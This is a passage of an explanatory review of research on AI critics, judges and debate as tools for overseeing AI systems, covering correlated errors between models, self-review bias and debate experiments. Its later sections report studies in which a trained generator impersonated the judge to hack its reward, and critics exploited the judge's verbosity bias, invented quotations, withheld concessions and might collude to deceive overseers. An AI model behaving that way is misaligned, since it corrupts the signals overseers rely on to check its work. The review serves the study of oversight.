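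It is harder to judge whether a criticism matters. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The three AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewers, but their correct ones were more often important. About 26% of the issues the AI reviewers raised did not appear in the human reviews.

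Nobody had a complete list of flaws, so these ratings do not measure how many the AI reviewers missed. A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points a given human reviewer had made, and a second human reviewer raised about 26%. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which limited their coverage. They also struggled with methods customary in particular subfields, exaggerated minor issues, and lost track of details in long papers with many supplementary files.

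*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that three open models, when asked to look for "clear errors" in articles from eight journals, each claimed to find them in most articles. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, did so in nearly every article. Some of these claims may be correct, since Bianchi and colleagues found at least one suspected mistake in 99.2% of the papers they checked. But a warning about nearly every article does not help an overseer decide which ones to investigate.

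### When a critic makes the result worse

People can ignore a false alarm if they recognise it, but a critic can do more damage when an automated system follows its advice. In *The Critic Can Hurt*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a program that searches for a good way to make predictions from a table of data. The program could try only eight of 96 possible designs. After each attempt, a language model assessed the results and chose the next design. At the end, the program kept the design with the best validation score. The study compared this method with picking eight designs at random.

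With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, as the critic, the search did worse than random choice on seven of eight datasets. The measure was AUC, the probability that a design scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. On the worst dataset, the AUC was 0.93 with random choice and 0.68 with the critic.

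Since the program always keeps its best design so far, bad advice can only waste attempts. An occasional random mistake does little harm, because the program would otherwise have chosen at random. A critic does real damage when it keeps steering the search away from good designs. In one run, the critic praised a strong design from the first round in every later round, yet kept proposing worse alternatives.

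Du and colleagues describe this with a simplified model. In a fraction q of the rounds, the critic gives good advice that is worth m random attempts. In a fraction β, its advice is so bad that the attempt is wasted. Every other round is worth one random attempt. Over T rounds, the search is then worth an average of

T × (1 + q(m − 1) − β)

random attempts. Suppose there are eight rounds and the critic gives good advice worth two attempts in 20% of them, but wastes 50%. The search is worth only 8 × (1 + 0.2 − 0.5) = 5.6 random attempts, so the program would do better without the critic. In this model, a critic can help only if q(m − 1) is greater than β, and even that does not guarantee a benefit.

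The experiment is limited as evidence about critics because a single response from the model both assessed the results and chose the next design, so the harm may have come from poor choices rather than poor criticism. There was also little to gain, since even ideal advice would have improved the result by only about 0.005. Most of the harm disappeared on the three datasets that Du and colleagues tested with 250 designs and 20 rounds. Stronger critics generally did less harm, but Llama 3.3 70B still did worse than random choice on five of six datasets.

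In a further test on six datasets, a simple safeguard removed the average loss. Whenever the critic's latest suggestion did not beat the best result so far, the program ignored the critic for the next round and chose at random. The program could do this because it had a score for every design it tried. An overseer who cannot check an AI system's work has no such score and would need another way to notice that the critic's advice was making things worse.

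## Whether a critic makes the same mistakes as the model it checks

A critic can help an overseer find a system's mistakes only where it doesn't make the same mistakes itself. Suppose an AI system writes a medical guide that wrongly describes two drugs as safe to take together. If the critic has the same false belief, the guide passes review because of this false agreement. Even a critic that catches 95% of false claims in tests could miss the system's errors, because the 5% it misses could be the claims the system gets wrong.

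### The cost of shared errors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. Two models judge the same set of false claims. The first wrongly accepts a share p1 of them and the second a share p2. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and rises as they overlap more. Then

false agreement = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1))·√(p2(1 − p2)).

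The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose that out of 1,000 false claims, one model accepts 100 (10%) and a better one accepts 50 (5%):

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | False claims that both accept | False agreement | Share of the better model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5% | 90% |
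| 0.26 | 22 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 29 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 | 5% | 0% |

The last column is the share of the better model's errors that the weaker model rejects, or 1 − (false agreement ÷ the smaller error rate). With a correlation of 0.26, for example, the weaker model accepts 22 of the better model's 50 errors and rejects the other 28.

A critic exposes more errors when it is the better of the two models. It then finds 78 of the weaker model's 100 errors if the correlation between the two models' errors is 0.26, and 71 if it is 0.36. A weaker critic exposes only about half of the better model's errors. Correlated errors therefore reduce a critic's effectiveness more when the system it checks is more capable than it is. The formula leaves out false alarms, and an overseer cannot tell from a disagreement between two models which one is wrong.

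### Critics from another model family

An overseer might hope to reduce shared mistakes by choosing a critic from a different family, such as a Qwen model to check a Llama model. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families. The models had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, and they judged claims from five datasets on subjects such as simple facts, popular misconceptions and film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of two models and a dataset. To compare families, the researchers read each model's verdicts with two kinds of probe, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity.

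With the first kind, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing that two models come from different families is little help in predicting how many errors they share.

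In the worked example, the same drop in correlation removed about a quarter of the false agreement. The real models made more mistakes, accepting roughly a fifth of the false claims, so chance overlap accounted for about half of their false agreement. Pairing models from different families does not reduce that half. The comparison was also slightly unfair to mixed pairs, because two families had only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement fell by about one percentage point with the first kind of probe and stayed at 8.4% with the second. Among pairs of similar size, even the one-point difference could have been due to chance.

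These models judged fixed claims, not each other's work. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may be more correlated when one model checks what another has written. But they also turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it, and a critic that works through an argument might notice errors it would miss when giving a quick verdict. The study is good evidence that model family is a poor predictor of shared errors, but it does not measure how many errors a critic would miss in practice.

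### Detecting shared errors without the right answers

To use the formula, an overseer needs to know which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test that does not require this. They pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, and ask both models about each claim separately. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The overseer can count these cases without knowing any arithmetic, and the count is a lower bound on false agreement.

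The bound misses what Gorbett and colleagues call shared flips, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Each model's answers are consistent, so a shared flip looks the same as agreement on the truth. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The test certifies six shared errors and misses four. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no one can raise this bound from the verdicts alone without assumptions about which claims are true.

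After a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the test detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, but the test could establish only that at least 2% to 11% was. A model trained to answer consistently rarely contradicts itself, so this lower bound can be close to zero even when the model shares many errors with another. The test is therefore least informative about consistent critics, the kind an overseer would most like to use. It also requires pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, and these are hard to write for a research plan or a legal argument.

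Another approach, described in *JuryProbe* (2026), is to estimate when a panel of AI judges is likely to share an error. When that risk is high, the system checks the claims the panel accepted against outside sources instead of relying on the judges' agreement.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

Models from different companies often fail in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated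 connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did models that were more accurate, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They used a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

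similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91% instead, that is 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models were more similar. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and its cause is still unclear. If it continues, critics will share more of a system's errors just as those errors become harder for people to find.

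Shared errors also distort the scores that AI judges give. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

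Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. Such a judge would be too lenient with a system that shares its mistakes and would wrongly report errors in a better one.

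Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes in such a panel gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. But Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

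Correlations between pairs of models can also miss failures that a whole group shares. Suppose models A, B and C each get two of four questions wrong. In one case, A and B fail the first question, A and C fail the second, B and C fail the third, and none fail the fourth. In another case, only A fails the first, only B fails the second, only C fails the third, and all three fail the fourth. Each pair shares one error in both cases, so the correlations are the same, but the second case includes a question that every model gets wrong.

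In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed the same problem. They all failed 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. No vote among the models could have produced the right answer to those 17 problems. Criticism might still have helped, because a model that cannot solve a problem may be able to spot a false step in someone else's solution.

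### When a model reviews its own work

A critic with the same weights as the system it checks is likely to share the most errors with it, and may also favour its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* summarises earlier research on this preference. Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and linked this ability to a preference for that text. Wataoka and colleagues suggested that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, which includes their own. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that the preference extends to text from related models. Some of the preference may be justified, since a stronger model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

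*Self-Attribution Bias* avoids this problem by having a model judge the same work in different settings. In a new conversation, a correct code patch had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than an incorrect one. This fell to 92% when the model rated a patch it had written earlier in the conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. The ratings of incorrect patches rose the most. Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference, so the bias seems to come from continuing a conversation in which it has already committed to the patch. More reasoning did not reliably help.

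The bias was much weaker when the patch came from another model. A developer who tests a self-reviewing model only on other models' code could therefore overestimate how well it will review its own.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied a related failure by placing the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Many models that readily corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 = 3 let the mistake stand when it appeared in their own answer. Tsui defined the blind spot as

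1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own answer / accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error but 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

These models had the knowledge to correct the error, since adding the word "Wait" after it reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples that almost never show a model correcting itself. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, so it may be smaller in newer systems.

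However, Tsui had inserted these errors. When models saw errors they had made themselves, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have known enough to catch more, and the experiment cannot show why they missed the rest. But it suggests that a new conversation, which removes the bias towards earlier output, may still leave most of a model's own mistakes undetected. A separate critic could help in those cases if it does not make the same mistakes.

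Even relevant knowledge may not help a critic. In an exploratory analysis of code reviews, *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) found that Claude Opus accepted wrong patches more often on problems whose official fix it could fully recall.

### Whether accuracy matters more than difference

An overseer could choose the most accurate critic, whatever its origin, and the formula gives this idea some support. Suppose a system accepts 10% of false claims. A critic from the same family accepts 5%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.36 with the system's, so 2.9% of false claims get past both. A critic from another family has a lower correlation, 0.26, but accepts 10% of false claims, so 3.3% get past both. The second critic would be the better choice only if it accepted less than about 7.7% of false claims.

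A study of code review also favours accuracy. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 competition problems and review each other's programs and their own. The reviewer could not run the code, and it submitted either the original program or a corrected one. These are the shares of final programs that passed all tests:

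| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Reviews by a different model, GPT-5.5, made Claude's programs worse, breaking 13 that had worked and repairing three. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs, it got most of the benefit that Claude's reviews gave, a net gain of 15 working programs compared with 21. A reviewer that only reported flaws would probably do less harm, since the overseer could reject its mistaken objections.

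Other evidence favours critics that differ from the model they check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which 37 models checked each other's actual solutions to nine sets of problems. It measures how much more often accepted solutions were right than solutions overall. If a model solves 60% of problems, and a checker accepts 90% of the right solutions and 30% of the wrong ones, about 82% of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the checker instead accepts 60% of the wrong solutions, the gain is only 9 points.

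Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking those of other families. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the ones it was checking, the more wrong solutions it accepted. Training in reasoning made models better at checking other families' work but worse at checking their own. Part of the difference may arise because a strong model that checks itself has few errors to find, while other families' solutions include many by weaker models. Strong reasoning models also often check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to catch.

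The gains were larger in mathematics and logic than on factual questions. A checker can often test a calculation without already knowing the answer, but it generally has to know a fact to check it. A difference in knowledge between the checker and the model may therefore matter most on questions that reasoning alone can't settle.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 errors planted in them. Claude in a new session did about as well as GPT-5.4, but the two found partly different errors. One review by each found 56.7% of the errors in total, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability as well as its difference from Claude. A small, cheap model from another company did no better than Claude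 reviewing its own work. Planted errors are a weak test of whether two models share mistakes, and Song could not fully verify the records of Claude's reviews.

Chen found that among groups of equally good models, those with less correlated errors performed better together. But combining models rarely beat the best single model, because the others were usually worse and there was no reliable way to tell when to trust them instead. For most systems, an overseer should therefore look first for a critic that is good at the task, and then for one whose errors differ from the model's.

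This advice fails when the system is already the most accurate model available. An equally accurate critic that shares all the system's errors would expose none of them. In the first worked example, a critic with twice the system's error rate and a correlation of 0.26 exposed 56% of the system's errors. A weaker model can also contain knowledge that a stronger one lacks. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones. These models correctly answered 42% of the questions that the weaker model got right and that strong models trained on correct answers got wrong.

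Gorbett and colleagues recommend choosing critics by measuring both accuracy and shared error on work similar to what they will check. For tasks that people cannot check, developers would have to measure these on easier work. The findings on more capable models give some reason to expect that errors will overlap more on the harder work.

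## Whether a weaker judge can use what critics say

A critic that finds a real flaw helps the overseer only if the judge then reaches a better verdict. Suppose a critic reports that a program crashes when its input is an empty list. The judge can check this by tracing the program on an empty list. A judge who takes the critic's word for it will be wrong whenever the critic is wrong, and one who ignores the report gains nothing from it. Researchers test whether criticism improves verdicts by asking judges to rule on questions whose answers the researchers already know.

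### Debates about a hidden text

Most early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories about 28,000 characters long. Each question came with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two people who could read the story each defended one of the answers, and a judge who had never read it chose between the answers. The debaters could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge knew they were real. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team.

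The judge decided when to stop and earned a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. Without the penalty, the debaters could have gone on until they had revealed the whole story. A judge who gives the correct answer an 80% chance scores −0.32 before the penalty, so another round is worthwhile only if it raises that probability to about 83%.

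Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer unopposed. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, and the judge can ask questions. Consultancy represents a worst case of ordinary training, in which a single model learns to convince a rater. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter.

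The judges' mistakes suggest that debate may work better with more skilled experts, while consultancy may work worse. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater might have found. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilled consultant would probably do this more often. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, however, debate did no better than consultancy.

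Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, obtained better results with language models as the experts. They used the same kind of question, with both people and models as judges:

| Judge | Correct without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

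Khan and colleagues also made the experts more persuasive by having one model write several arguments for each turn and another pick the one it rated most likely to convince the judge. This made judges more accurate in debates, because the selection helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side, but less accurate with consultants. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar contrast when the models were trained. Judges became 4 points more accurate when the debaters had learned by playing against copies of themselves, while training consultants brought no such gain.

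A judge who cannot see the story can learn a lot from one well-chosen quotation, but an overseer may be able to read a whole program and still not know whether it works. Early evidence on whether debate helps with this second kind of problem was mixed. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic, mostly without hidden information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes their gains over consultancy as smaller. According to Carro and colleagues, debate offered little benefit over letting the judge answer directly, and it could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

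### When the judge can see the work

In the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), one model, the proposer, solves a problem. The same model also plays the critic, which says whether it agrees with the solution and why. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model from the same family, which sees both the problem and the solution, judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. No model has to defend an answer it considers wrong. In earlier experiments, consultants had to do so half of the time, which may have made consultancy look worse than it is.

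The tasks were 976 programming-competition problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. The researchers used a measure called macro-F1, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. F1 is calculated separately for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect":

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c).

The F1 for a verdict is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of times the judge gives that verdict rightly, b is the number of times it gives it wrongly, and c is the number of times it fails to give it when it applies. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose that 60 of 100 solutions are right and a judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 for "correct" is 120 / (120 + 40) = 0.75, but its F1 for "incorrect" is 0, so its macro-F1 is only 0.375, or 37.5 points.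 A judge that approves 54 of the right solutions and 12 of the wrong ones scores about 81 points.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 post about the same research, give the scores for each format. These are the results for the five original pairings, in points:

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | One critique, no rebuttals |
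|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 | 89.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 | 76.1 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 84.6 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 | 77.3 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 | 75.2 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on three pairings and made no significant difference on the other two. A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the gain on the larger Qwen pairing to 7.3 points by improving the judge's performance after consultancy.

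In the three successful pairings, judges approved fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many right ones as before. The critics gave the judges specific grounds for rejection, such as an input on which a program failed. When the verdict serves as a reward in training, approving fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because approving a wrong solution reinforces flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

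The last column of the table shows that one critique gave almost all of the benefit. On the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. An overseer who wants a single verdict can therefore skip the rebuttals, at least on tasks like these.

### What the judge has to do with a critique

According to the paper, debate helps when the critic tells right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge does alone and the judge checks what the critic says. Every model in the study was better at checking solutions than at producing them. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems classified 76–91% of solutions correctly. This held even in the two pairings where debate failed, so a critic's advantage over the proposer does not predict whether debate will help. In those two pairings, the critic was no better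 at classifying solutions than the judge was alone.

The transcripts also show that judges differed in how often they checked the solution themselves. In the successful pairings, the judge did so in 91–100% of correct verdicts after debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debates, where it tended to summarise what the critic had said. The smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. A critic may therefore make a weak judge less careful.

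But a judge who checks a critique may still miss the critic's mistakes. In the June post, Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen pairing's judge had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Recall is the share of cases the judge identifies correctly. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably mostly "rubber stamping" the critics' verdicts. If so, the overseer mostly gets the critic's judgement, not an independent check on it. That was useful here because the critics were better than the judges and gained nothing by misleading them, but a critic that gained from misleading such a judge would be much more dangerous.

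A commenter on the post raised a related objection, that the method was closer to an elaborate grader than to adversarial debate because the critics could agree with the proposer and had no reward for winning. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate simply because judges approve fewer solutions after hearing a critic. Elasky and colleagues replied that two judges approving solutions at random, at the rates observed on the larger Qwen pairing (79.0% after debates and 86.4% after consultancy), would differ by only about one point in macro-F1. Plain accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 points on the three successful pairings.

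The mathematics results added in June show that debate's apparent benefit depends on what it is compared with. For the gpt-oss pairing, debate scored 74.6 points and consultancy 68.2, but a judge who saw only the solution scored 75.0. Consultancy lowered the score because a one-sided defence made the judge more willing to approve wrong answers, and debate only avoided that loss. With the larger Qwen models, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points but beat the solution alone by only about 5. Debate helped more on the puzzles and programs, where it beat the solution alone by 15 to 19 points.

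Five pairings, or eight counting those in mathematics, are too few to establish a general rule. The two explanations are also hard to separate from each other and from overall ability, because the judges that didn't check were weaker models facing critics with no advantage. A developer could still test both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a critic.

### People and models as judges

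In an October 2026 paper, Carro and colleagues studied judges who already had an opinion. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements in each pair. In one pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government restricted an existing market for supersonic flight, and the false one was that it was only funding exploratory research. Someone who believes supersonic airliners never existed will find the false statement more likely. About half of the human judges started with such a mistaken belief about their topic.

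Each person gave an answer, read one debate and answered again. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance. The improvement after debates is real but modest. The debate group began below 50%, so they would have gained almost nine points just by abandoning their beliefs and guessing, and more than four in ten still chose the false statement afterwards.

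*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern in people's judgements of claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. With consultancy, accuracy fell most among people with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to 55.9%. Consultants also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

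Debate had mixed effects on the language models that Carro and colleagues used as judges:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these judges, only people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 4B changed in accuracy by more than chance could explain. Gemma, a very small model, ended up no more accurate than random guessing. The other models probably knew most of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate and could be talked out of correct answers. Most of them were still far more accurate than the people. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would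 also explain the strong results with hidden texts.

They also instructed some judge models to hold a particular belief, right or wrong, about the topic. For Claude Sonnet 4, debate tended to strengthen the assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was right and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its induced errors, and its accuracy when assigned a wrong belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions asked the models both to adopt a perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so these results may partly measure how each model follows conflicting instructions.

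Combining several people's verdicts helped. When votes were weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion tended to push judges toward wrong answers. In panels of three, a judge who alone held the right belief gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong belief adopted the correct answer 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven judges, drawn at random from five different models, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. But these judges also had different personas, so the gain may not come from the mix of models.

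### Training a generator and a critic together

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most experiments have used models not trained to debate. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from August 2026, tests debate training. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's reward comes from another model's verdict.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses competition mathematics problems. A generator, Alice, writes a solution, a critic, Bob, writes a critique of it, and a judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. A single network of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both Alice and Bob and learns from both roles. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which training never changes. It gives eight separate verdicts on each debate. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her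 favour and Bob's is the share against her, so six verdicts for Alice give her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

For comparison, Alice was also trained alone against the same judge. Her solutions improved at first, but then her accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. She had learned to impersonate the judge or an approving critic, and did so in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Tricks that exploit a weakness in the judge spread easily because they work on almost any problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some.

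With Bob present, the judge's verdicts remained about as closely related to the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Her peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training with the true answers as the reward gave 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the accuracy lost by using a fallible judge. The gain is only about two points, and it rests on four training runs with debate, three without and one with true answers. The stability matters more. On work that nobody can check, developers cannot see when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that does not get worse if they continue too long. But debate training also used a learning rate four times lower and devoted about half of each batch to Bob, so slower learning may account for part of the delay in exploiting the judge.

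### How critics exploit the judge

Debate worked only after the researchers limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favour longer arguments (a verbosity bias), and Bob was rewarded for exploiting this. In the blog post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind team reports that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If Bob wins whether or not Alice is right, her reward does not reflect the quality of her solution.

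The 150-word limit may be too tight for explaining a subtle error. It also did not stop other tactics. Bob sometimes pointed to steps that Alice had skipped, but he also used bold type and capital letters and quibbled over the wording of problems. In one version, his instructions were to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely later, because admitting that Alice was right lowered his reward.

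These tactics became worse with a weaker judge. When the researchers switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited it to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice rebut him made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought her accuracy nearly back to the level that debate had reached with the stronger judge. Rebuttals had not helped with the stronger judge. This fits the finding that rebuttals added nothing when critics had no reward for winning. A rebuttal may be worth adding mainly when a critic has learned to bluff and the judge cannot detect it.

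Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar way and saw more exploitation of the judge. Their proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In debates with rebuttals, the critic approved a solution at first and then called it wrong in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Accuracy can improve even when the judge rejects most correct solutions, as long as it rejects wrong ones more often. If a correct solution wins 20% of the time and a wrong one wins 5%, the proposer gets more reward for being right.

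*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the difference partly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues used an easier set that their model had nearly mastered before training, so it had little left to learn about either solving or criticising. A critic that finds few real errors may also have more to gain from inventing some. In both projects, critics learned to mislead the judge, and the Google DeepMind team expects this to happen unless developers restrict the players.

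The team accepts a dishonest Bob as long as pressure from him improves Alice's solutions, because after training developers keep only her first response and discard the critic. An overseer who wants to know what is wrong with a particular piece of work can't rely on a critic trained this way, because it will object to good work too. The approach also assumes that both sides try to win. Two copies of a model that already aimed to deceive the judge could collude instead.

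### Whether the critic has to learn as well

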